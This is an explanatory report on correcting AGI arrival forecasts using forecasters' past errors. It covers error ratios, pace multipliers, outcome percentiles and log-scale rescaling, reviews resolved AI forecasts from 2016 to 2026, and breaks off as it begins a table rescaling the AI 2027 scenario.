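# Correcting AI timeline forecasts by their past errors

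## What it means to recalibrate a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Surveys, research groups and forecasting websites publish dates for its arrival, and the dates differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so no forecaster has a track record on it. But many of the same forecasters have track records on smaller questions, such as benchmark scores or AI companies' revenues. Recalibrating an AGI forecast means adjusting it based on those records. This requires a forecast to start from (the base forecast) and some idea of how wrong forecasts of that kind have tended to be, and in which direction. It does not require new information about AI.

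Suppose a forecaster predicted that four AI events would happen after 12, 16, 24 and 36 months, and they happened after 6, 8, 12 and 18. Each took half as long as she predicted. If she now predicts AGI in ten years, should we correct her forecast to five?

If four events each arrived in half the time a forecaster predicted, and she now predicts AGI in ten years, halving that number might correct her forecast, since four misses in the same direction suggest a habit. But she may have noticed the habit and already shortened her AGI forecast. A single surprise, such as a better way of training models, may have brought all four events forward. Her list may leave out forecasts that are still open, including some that are already overdue. And if her earlier forecasts had very wide ranges, an event arriving in half the time would not be unusual.

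### Waiting times, errors and percentiles

"Ten years" is a point forecast, a single number. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a probabilistic forecast, which gives a distribution. For every date, the distribution gives the probability that the event has happened by then. The median is the date at which that probability reaches 50%, and the quartiles are the dates at which it reaches 25% and 75%. The interquartile range, which runs from the first of these quartiles to the other, holds half the probability. Suppose the forecaster's AGI distribution has its median at ten years and its quartiles at five and twenty.

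The waiting time runs from the day of the forecast to the day of the event. Once a question has a known answer and someone has scored the forecasts on it, it counts as a resolved question, and the forecaster's error on it fits in one number:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{actual waiting time}}{\text{forecast median waiting time}}$$

Below 1, the event came sooner than forecast. All four of her ratios are 0.5.

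Forecasters' error ratios fall on both sides of 1. Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months, including some of his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025. If his forecast is read as a prediction of when AI would pass 32%, he expected a wait of about 16 months and the actual wait was less than five, an error ratio below 0.3. The leaders of AI companies erred in the other direction. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they promised in six months took between six and 18, so their ratios were 1 to 3. Each forecaster or group therefore needs its own correction.

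Some forecasters measure speed instead. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development with numerical predictions. The group's follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026), compared the predictions for 2025 with events using a pace multiplier, the actual speed of progress divided by the forecast speed. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as forecast. The aggregate was roughly 0.65. If progress stays at the same fraction of the forecast speed throughout (constant scaling), the pace multiplier is 1 divided by the error ratio, so 0.65 corresponds to waits about 1.54 times as long as the scenario's. Forecasters can estimate a pace multiplier before the predicted event happens, whereas they have to wait for the event to calculate an error ratio.

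Neither number takes account of how sure the forecaster was. The outcome percentile does. It is the point of the forecast distribution at which the true value fell: if $F(t)$ is the forecast probability that the event happens by time $t$, and the event happens at $t^*$, the outcome percentile is $F(t^*)$. An event that arrives exactly on the median scores 0.5, and one that arrives earlier than nearly the whole distribution allowed scores close to 0. (Statisticians call this the probability integral transform.)

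If the forecaster's four earlier distributions had the same shape as her AGI one, with quartiles at half and double the median, each event landed on her lower quartile, at 0.25. If she had instead put the quartiles at a quarter and four times the median, the events would have landed at about 0.37, assuming a distribution that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The error ratios are the same in both cases, but the second record reflects much less badly on the forecaster.

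A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) defines this formally as the outcome falling below the forecast's $\alpha$-quantile with a frequency of about $\alpha$, for every level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Outcome percentiles should then be spread evenly from 0 to 1, with about half of all outcomes inside the interquartile ranges and about a quarter below the lower quartile. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so a single event such as AGI could make a forecaster look wrong but could hardly settle whether they were calibrated.

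### Bias and spread

A forecast distribution can be wrong in its centre or its width. Bias is an average error in one direction, with events repeatedly coming earlier than the median or repeatedly coming later. Spread is the width of the distribution. If it is too narrow, outcomes fall outside the range too often, and if it is too wide, they bunch in the middle. Bosse and colleagues describe how these errors appear in a histogram of outcome percentiles. Bias usually tilts the histogram into a triangle. Ranges that are too narrow produce a U shape, with outcomes heaped at both ends, and ranges that are too wide produce a hump. The aim is a flat histogram, though they add that some plainly miscalibrated forecasters produce one too.

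Correcting a forecast's bias shifts the whole distribution earlier or later, and correcting its spread widens or narrows the distribution around its median. A wide enough range will cover almost any outcome, but it gives the reader almost no information. The usual rule, which Bosse and colleagues take from earlier work on forecast evaluation, is to make the distribution as narrow as possible while keeping it calibrated.

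Both corrections work better on the logarithm of the waiting time than on the waiting time itself. Suppose one event took half its forecast wait and another took double. The plain average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which would make the forecaster 25% too early on average, but on a logarithmic scale the two errors cancel and the average ratio is 1. Working with logarithms also keeps every corrected waiting time positive, whereas a forecaster who learns from long-range questions to subtract three years from every date will put some short-range events in the past.

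With logarithms, a correction needs only two numbers. If $m$ is the median wait and $T$ any other point of the base forecast, the corrected point is

$$T' = k \, m \left(\frac{T}{m}\right)^{s}$$

where $k$ moves the centre and $s$ changes the width. For the forecaster with a median of ten years and quartiles of five and twenty, $k = 0.5$ and $s = 1$ give a median of five years and quartiles of 2.5 and ten. Leaving the centre alone and setting $s = 2$ keeps the median at ten but moves the quartiles to 2.5 and 40. The lower quartile lands in the same place both times, so someone who cares only about the chance of AGI within 2.5 years gets the same answer, 25%, from two opposite diagnoses.

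Using a logarithmic scale assumes that errors grow in proportion to the wait. If an event forecast to take one year happens six months early, the corresponding error for a 24-year forecast is twelve years. If the six months came from something with a fixed length, such as a company bringing one product launch forward, this scaling is wrong and the long forecast needs hardly any correction.

### Two base forecasts

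This report corrects two published forecasts as they stood in 2026. Their medians differ by about twenty years, which makes them a fair test of how much a correction matters.

Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts, about 1,900 of them on when someone will devise, test and publicly announce "the first general AI system". The pooled median was 8 November 2030, with a displayed range of 26 March 2028 to October 2036. That is the interquartile range, since the page for a related question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), labels the ends of its range "lower 25%" and "upper 75%". The snapshot was taken between mid-May and late October 2026. The waits below run from the end of July, near the middle of that window, and starting three months earlier or later would change the median wait by about 6%.

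The other forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts, skilled generalist forecasters known as superforecasters, and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers it collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. (The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.)

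| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, date | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |
| Metaculus, wait | 1.7 years | 4.3 years | 10.2 years |
| LEAP experts, date if before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| LEAP experts, wait | 13 years | 24 years | 39 years |

The Metaculus figures show why the logarithmic scale suits this kind of forecast. The median is 2.6 years after the lower quartile, and the upper quartile is 5.9 years after the median. Measured as ratios between waits, the two gaps are nearly equal, at 2.6 and 2.4. LEAP's ratios match slightly less closely, at 1.8 and 1.6. The table also shows that halving every wait takes about two years off the Metaculus median but twelve off LEAP's.

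LEAP's dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not come before 2100, so they need adjusting before they can be compared with the others. Including that chance lowers the probability of AGI by 2039 from 25% to 20%, lowers the probability by 2050 from 50% to 40%, and puts the overall median in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying the median answers to two separate questions. The 20% is hard to recalibrate because it has no dates to multiply, but if the experts do expect AI events too late, some of it presumably belongs before 2100.

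The two groups are also forecasting different events. The Metaculus question resolves when a single unified system can do four things: pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. LEAP's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor. LEAP's panelists forecast the year when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, which could be later than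 the year it first exists.

Sarma and colleagues judge that the Metaculus criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI, and that the need for checkable criteria probably makes forecast dates on such platforms earlier. That seems right for most of the criteria, though the model car task requires a robot and LEAP's definition does not. Some of the twenty-year gap therefore comes from different definitions of AGI, and no study of past errors can remove that part. Wording alone can change forecast dates by decades. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, produced a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

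### What every correction assumes

A correction based on past errors works only if someone has measured those errors fairly, there are enough of them, and future errors resemble them.

A forecast's past error is hard to measure fairly, even once the outcomes are known. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it averaged by category of prediction, and its main aggregates were between 58% and 66% of the forecast pace. Averaging over the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of the 15 were about computing power. The group had a sensible reason to prefer its own figure, since it regards computing power as less central than the other areas to tracking AI progress. But the same record supports lengthening the scenario's waits by 54% or by 19%, depending on how the grader takes the average. The choice of which questions to grade can matter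 just as much, as with the imaginary forecaster's overdue events.

Whether there are enough errors to justify a correction depends on how independent they are. If the imaginary forecaster was calibrated and her four events were independent, the chance of all four landing at or below her lower quartile was 1 in 256, and it would be unreasonable not to correct her. If a single surprise moved all four together, the chance was closer to 1 in 4, which is weak evidence of miscalibration. AI events often share causes. One new model can lead to results that beat forecasts for a mathematics benchmark, a coding benchmark and revenue within a few months. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied work because outcome percentiles are so often correlated.

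Recalibration's least supported assumption is that future errors will resemble past ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters may be well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions but poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones, and the AGI question is one of these. The pace of AI may also change. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded *AI 2027* again and found that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the pace it predicted, up from 65% six months earlier. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was speeding up the research. If that lasts, errors from slower years will be a poor guide to future ones. Past errors could also mislead in the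 other direction. The February grading expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would push dates later.

Forecasters also change. Metaculus users moved their median forecast for AGI from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Todd traced his own slow forecasts to two mistakes. He had placed many of them halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and he had misjudged how quickly benchmark scores climb once they leave the bottom of the scale. He had fixed both by the end of 2025 and reports that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Applying his old error ratio to his new forecasts would correct the same mistakes twice.

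## What resolved AI forecasts show

About half a dozen sets of AI forecasts have enough known outcomes to score. The oldest comes from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, and the newest covers 2026. If forecasters had always erred in the same direction, choosing a correction would be fairly easy, but they have not. Up to about 2021 they expected slightly too much progress, if they were biased at all. Since 2022 most of them have expected too little. Even within a single year, the direction depends on whether the question is about test scores, computing power, revenue or public opinion. (In what follows, a forecast is "too slow" if AI progress outran it and "too fast" if progress fell short of it.)

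### Milestones and yes-or-no questions up to 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high school history essay and winning at poker. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late 2019 survey that asked another 296 researchers about 18 of these milestones and four new ones. It compares the number of milestones AI had reached by 1 January 2022 with the number the forecasts implied. The 2016 forecasts implied that AI would have reached 3.92 milestones, and it had reached two. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, and it had reached one.

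Both groups predicted faster progress than occurred, but neither gap is large enough to mean much. The 95% intervals around the number of milestones implied by the forecasts ran from one to seven for the 2016 survey and from zero to four for the 2019 survey. The 2016 researchers also had a slightly different task. Grace asked them when a well-funded lab could reach each milestone within a year if it chose to, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted a milestone only once someone had reached it and publicly reported it. AI labs may have been able to reach several other milestones that nobody had attempted.

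The two milestones that AI did reach both came earlier than researchers had forecast. The poker program Pluribus beat top players in July 2019, about two years before the median forecast from 2016. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari video games in March 2020, while the 2016 median was late 2033. Even researchers surveyed in autumn 2019, about six months before the result, gave a median of 2024. Taken alone, these two results suggest that AI researchers' forecasts were far too late, but the full count leans slightly toward forecasts being too early.

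In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded the whole 2016 list and found no bias in either direction. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, counting those still overdue as late. Most of the early ones involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs. The overdue ones included the video games StarCraft and Angry Birds, and folding laundry.

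Alexander then graded the same milestones against Grace's repeat survey from the summer of 2022. This time nine had come early and none late, and eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals. Three of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered, so they are a poor test of foresight. But ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed, reached five more, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

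Alexander suggests that researchers did so much worse on the same questions six years later because many of them gave each task a longer wait the harder it sounded, whatever the year, and were not really forecasting dates. Between the two surveys, the median milestone's forecast date became three years later, halfway between the zero-year shift expected from a fixed date and the six-year shift expected from a fixed wait. Forecasts made this way can look accurate in 2016 and hopeless in 2022, and an error ratio from the first survey would have been useless for correcting the second.

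The grading is also less reliable than these counts suggest. Alexander gives the 2016 median forecast for poker as 2019, the year Pluribus achieved it, so he has it arriving on time. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and combined the curves, which gave a median of mid-2021 and made Pluribus two years early. They also count the Atari milestone as met in 2020, but Alexander, in a list compiled three years later, judged that AI still fell short of the best human Atari players.

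Like the researchers in Zhang and colleagues' counts, Metaculus users expected more AI developments than occurred. By mid-2021 the site had resolved 45 yes-or-no questions about AI, 41 of which asked whether some development would happen by a certain date. The users' median probabilities implied that 17.5 of the 41 would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would overestimate the total by at least that much only 2.5% of the time.

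That sounds stronger than it is. The questions were not independent, since a fast or slow year for AI would affect many of them at once. The result is also sensitive to how the crowd's forecast is defined: with the lower quartile of users' probabilities in place of the median, the expected number falls to 13.7, and 11 or fewer becomes a one-in-four event. And every question ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days, so the set has little to teach about waits of a decade. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, sums up the evidence from these questions and 23 numeric and date questions as weak and inconclusive. (The 16 numeric ones split evenly, eight too slow and eight too fast.)

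### Test scores pull away from other measures

Prieto's study was the first of these to sort errors by kind of question. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where he worked, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus and offered prize money for accuracy. The questions had horizons from six months to more than six years, and by June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Prieto calculated the outcome percentile for each of these, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress.

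Across all 69 questions, the percentiles were spread about as evenly as an unbiased forecaster's would be. But when he split the questions into four groups, he found that errors in different directions had cancelled out. The forecasts underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of new papers. They also slightly overestimated growth in economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but by no more than chance could explain. The difference between benchmarks and each of the other groups was statistically significant. The average over all the questions suggested no correction, but new forecasts of the same kinds would have needed one in at least three of the four groups, and possibly in economics too.

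Prieto doubts that the questions about computing and the number of new papers are relevant to AGI. Many of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month window may depend more on conference deadlines than on underlying growth. Leaving out both groups removes most of the evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The remaining questions are still not much of a guide, since forecasting was poor in general. About 30% of the forecasts scored worse than spreading probability evenly over the possible range, and most came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

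Sarma and colleagues describe a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also expected too little progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The superforecasters missed by the widest margin and, unlike the AI experts, had not improved by the second year. Metaculus users and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

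The superforecasters did badly again in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022 to forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of these were about AI capabilities, and the table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

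| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

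All four results surprised both groups in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence than four independent surprises because the same few language models produced most of the progress on all four. The Olympiad result is weaker still because participants forecast the year of the first gold medal, and that question could be resolved by 2025 only if the medal had been won by then. The other three questions probably asked for the best score by a fixed date, which would avoid this problem.

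Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in green energy, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI and further off on green energy, as they would be if they just expected more of technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

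Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Pooling the forecasts helped a lot, and there was weak evidence that the pooled forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. These results cover every subject and may not hold for AI benchmark scores alone. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen and quantities that change slowly, and AI benchmark scores fit neither description.

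### Forecasts for 2025

In late 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey on what would happen by the end of 2025. It attracted 421 forecasters, mostly through social media and a newsletter. They were far from a cross-section of experts. Most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks:

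| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

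Two forecasts were nearly exact, two underestimated progress and one overestimated it. This is a much better record than the 2022 tournament's. On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a reference solution by human experts, so scores are not percentages.

The second figure in some rows is the score after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, partway through the survey. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the median FrontierMath forecast from people who answered before the announcement was below 24%, so AI passed their end-of-2025 forecast before the year began. The near-perfect forecast of 40% depends heavily on people who answered after seeing o3.

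The RE-Bench result came from testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher, which would make the forecast too slow. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters expected 88% when the models Epoch AI had run had solved only 87% of the problems between them. Cybench is the clearest miss, but the 20-point gap is only about eight of its 40 tasks. Some respondents had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because it would attract scrutiny.

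Outside the benchmarks, the largest error was in forecasting revenue. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (December's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated starting figure therefore explains roughly half of the error. The other half is because revenue grew 4.8 times in a year, faster than forecasters expected.

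Raw forecast errors are hard to turn into a correction for AI timelines because some of them may not carry over to AGI forecasts. A forecaster who was wrong about the growth of AI revenue will probably make a related mistake about AGI, but one who was wrong because they copied an old figure from a questionnaire might not.

Forecasters overestimated how quickly public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it reached only 0.625%. OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models could be rose faster than they expected. Respondents' median probability that OpenAI would raise its rating was 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three. If the three were independent, these probabilities imply about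 a 12% chance of that, so the result is only slightly surprising.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey but still made errors in both directions. She reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had predicted faster progress than occurred on every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of $17 billion was much too low. She pointed out that this is the reverse of the usual view that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

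### Results from 2026

The 2026 results so far strongly suggest that forecasts have been too slow. Many come from LEAP, the expert panel whose AGI forecast is one of this report's two base forecasts. In April and May 2026, its members forecast METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, nearly nine-tenths of the growth that the median expert had expected over eight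 months had happened in under three weeks. By October, Todd judged that his forecast of about six hours was on track.

Older LEAP forecasts have fared worse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. According to Todd, it had reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

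Most LEAP panelists underestimated the share of work that AI would assist with by the end of 2025, but they probably overestimated how fast that share would grow. They expected 4%, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. They had been shown a starting figure of 2%, which the economists who produced it later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the same series, the share grew by about 40%, when panelists had expected it to double.

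Mathematics produced the largest errors. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000. Only one had been solved when the survey ran. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Todd reports that AI solved one in September 2026 and that by October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

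Linear interpolation between the median expert's 2030 and 2040 probabilities gives a 50% date of about 2038, a wait of nearly 13 years. The actual wait was about one year, which gives an error ratio a little under 0.1. AI researchers in general expected a longer wait. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, which Todd cites, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

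The LEAP figure somewhat overstates how wrong the experts were about mathematics. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Several panelists argued that this made 2027 and even 2030 nearly impossible however good AI became, so their forecasts were partly about the institute's procedures. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least even odds by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less, so a sizeable group was much less surprised than the median suggests.

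Cotra expected faster progress than most and made smaller errors. In January 2026 she chose five areas and named two tasks in each, an easier one that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about 20%. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had definitely managed two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel, and was on track for a fourth, making a coherent four-minute video. It was unclear whether it could manage the fifth, organising a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably managed one, doing mathematics research good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not writing the paper. It was still far from being able to organise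 a 100-guest wedding.

A calibrated forecaster would expect exactly four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones to be done by 31 December, so her forecasts look fine as probabilities. She nonetheless concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, a pace multiplier of 1.3 to 1.5, because so much had happened with over four months to go. She based that figure on her overall impression rather than a calculation, and it averages over mathematics, which was well ahead of schedule, and logistics and video, which were roughly on schedule.

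Her numerical forecasts also look too low. She forecast that METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she already thought this was too low. She also expected the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year, which she took to mean a score of about 80 to 85% on FrontierMath. Todd gives a FrontierMath score of 94% for September, already well above that range.

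Most of these 2026 results are biased toward finding forecasts too slow, because people scored the forecasts before their end dates. If AI passes a forecast early, anyone can call the forecast too slow right away, but if AI is falling behind, they have to wait until the deadline to call it too fast. Checking in October 2026 on a forecast for December 2026 or for 2030 can therefore show only that it was too slow. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too fast, but nobody can count it as a miss yet. Early scoring doesn't explain away errors as large as those on FrontierMath or the Millennium problems, but the share of 2026 forecasts that were too slow will probably fall once all of them have closed.

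### Direction by kind of question

Forecasts seem to have been too fast before 2022 and too slow since, but this may partly reflect a change in the questions. Much of the early evidence comes from yes-or-no questions and milestones, while much of the later evidence comes from benchmarks and mathematics, where AI has done unusually well. Prieto compared kinds of question within one tournament and found opposite errors, so the kind of question matters. Alexander compared the same milestones across two surveys and found that the errors went from balanced to entirely one-sided, so the date matters too. The forecaster also matters, since the scenario *AI 2027* was too fast about 2025, while most other forecasters were too slow about revenue that year.

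The direction of a correction can therefore depend on the record used. An AGI forecast would move later if corrected using the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus up to 2021, earlier using the 2022 tournament, and not at all using all 69 of Prieto's questions together.

| Kind of question | Outcomes up to mid-2023 | Outcomes from then to the end of 2025 | Outcomes in 2026, many of them provisional |
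|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too slow: Prieto, Sarma and colleagues | Too slow in the 2022 tournament: Forecasting Research Institute. Mixed in the AI Digest survey: Epoch AI | Too slow: Todd |
| Milestones and achievements | Forecasts from 2016 and 2019 balanced or slightly too fast: Zhang and colleagues, Alexander. Forecasts from 2022 too slow: Alexander | Too slow on the Mathematical Olympiad: Forecasting Research Institute | Too slow on mathematics, about right on logistics and video: Planned Obsolescence |
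| Revenue and other economic measures | Slightly too fast, possibly by chance: Prieto | Too slow: Epoch AI | Too slow: Todd |
| Computing power and number of papers | Too fast: Prieto | No scores in these sets | No scores in these sets |
| Public concern | No scores in these sets | Too fast: Epoch AI | No scores in these sets |

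## Multiplying waiting times by an error ratio

Once someone has chosen a record of past errors to trust, the simplest correction is to stretch or shrink the new forecast in the same proportion as the old waits. It takes four steps:

1. For each resolved forecast $i$, divide the actual wait by the forecast median wait to get the error ratio $r_i$.
2. Take the logarithm of each ratio and average the logarithms.
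3. Exponentiate the average to get a single multiplier, $k$.
4. Multiply every point of the new forecast's waiting-time distribution by $k$.

In symbols, with $T_p$ as the wait at any quantile $p$ of the new forecast:

$$k = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln r_i\right), \qquad T'_p = k\,T_p$$

Suppose a forecaster expected four events after 6, 12, 18 and 30 months, and they happened after 9, 6, 12 and 15. Her ratios are 1.5, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5, the average of their logarithms is −0.35, and $k$ is 0.71. If she gives AGI a median wait of ten years, with quartiles at five and twenty, the corrected median is 7.1 years and the corrected quartiles are 3.5 and 14.1. (Four events this scattered are too few to rule out a true ratio of 1.)

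The correction takes 1.5 years off her lower quartile, 2.9 off her median and 5.9 off her upper quartile. Multiplication removes the same fraction of every wait, so the shift in years grows with the horizon. An event she expects in one year moves three and a half months earlier, and one she expects in thirty years moves almost nine years earlier. The effect of an error in $k$ also grows with the horizon. If she had used 0.75 instead of 0.71, the one-year forecast would differ by about two weeks and the thirty-year forecast by 15 months.

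Averaging the logarithms gives the geometric mean of the ratios. A halved wait and a doubled wait then cancel, and the result is the same whether the forecaster records waits or speeds. The plain average of her four ratios is 0.79, which would move her ten-year median to 7.9 years. But if she had recorded the same events as pace multipliers (0.67, 2, 1.5 and 2), their plain average would be 1.54, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.65 and a median of 6.5 years. The geometric mean gives 7.1 years both times, because inverting a ratio only changes the sign of its logarithm. Unless all the ratios are equal, a plain average of speeds always gives the shortest corrected wait of the three methods, and a plain average of waits gives the longest.

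### Rescaling the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project has published the fullest use of this kind of correction, applied to its own scenario. It describes the method as writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are roughly on track, and then speeding up or slowing down the rest of the trajectory to match. The check comes first because if events had gone in a different direction, measuring their pace along the predicted path would make little sense. In February 2026 the group judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace. By August there was a clearer miss. The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and this had apparently not happened.

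*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a takeoff from the full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The takeoff was forecast to begin 21 months after publication, in January 2027, and to end after 33 months. At 65% of the forecast pace, the 21 months become 32 and the 33 become 51, so the takeoff runs from December 2027 to June 2029. This matches the February post's range of late 2027 to mid-2029, though the post does not show its calculation.

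In August the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70 to 90% and used 75% as its working figure. This time a footnote gives the calculation:

$$(2027 - 2025.25) \times \frac{1}{0.75} + 2025.25 = 2027.58$$

That is 28 months from April 2025, or August 2027, which the post rounds to mid-2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, also considered a pace of 60%, which makes the wait 35 months and starts the takeoff in March 2028. He gives this as "early 2028". The table applies the same formula to the other figures from the two gradings.

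| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Months until takeoff begins | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
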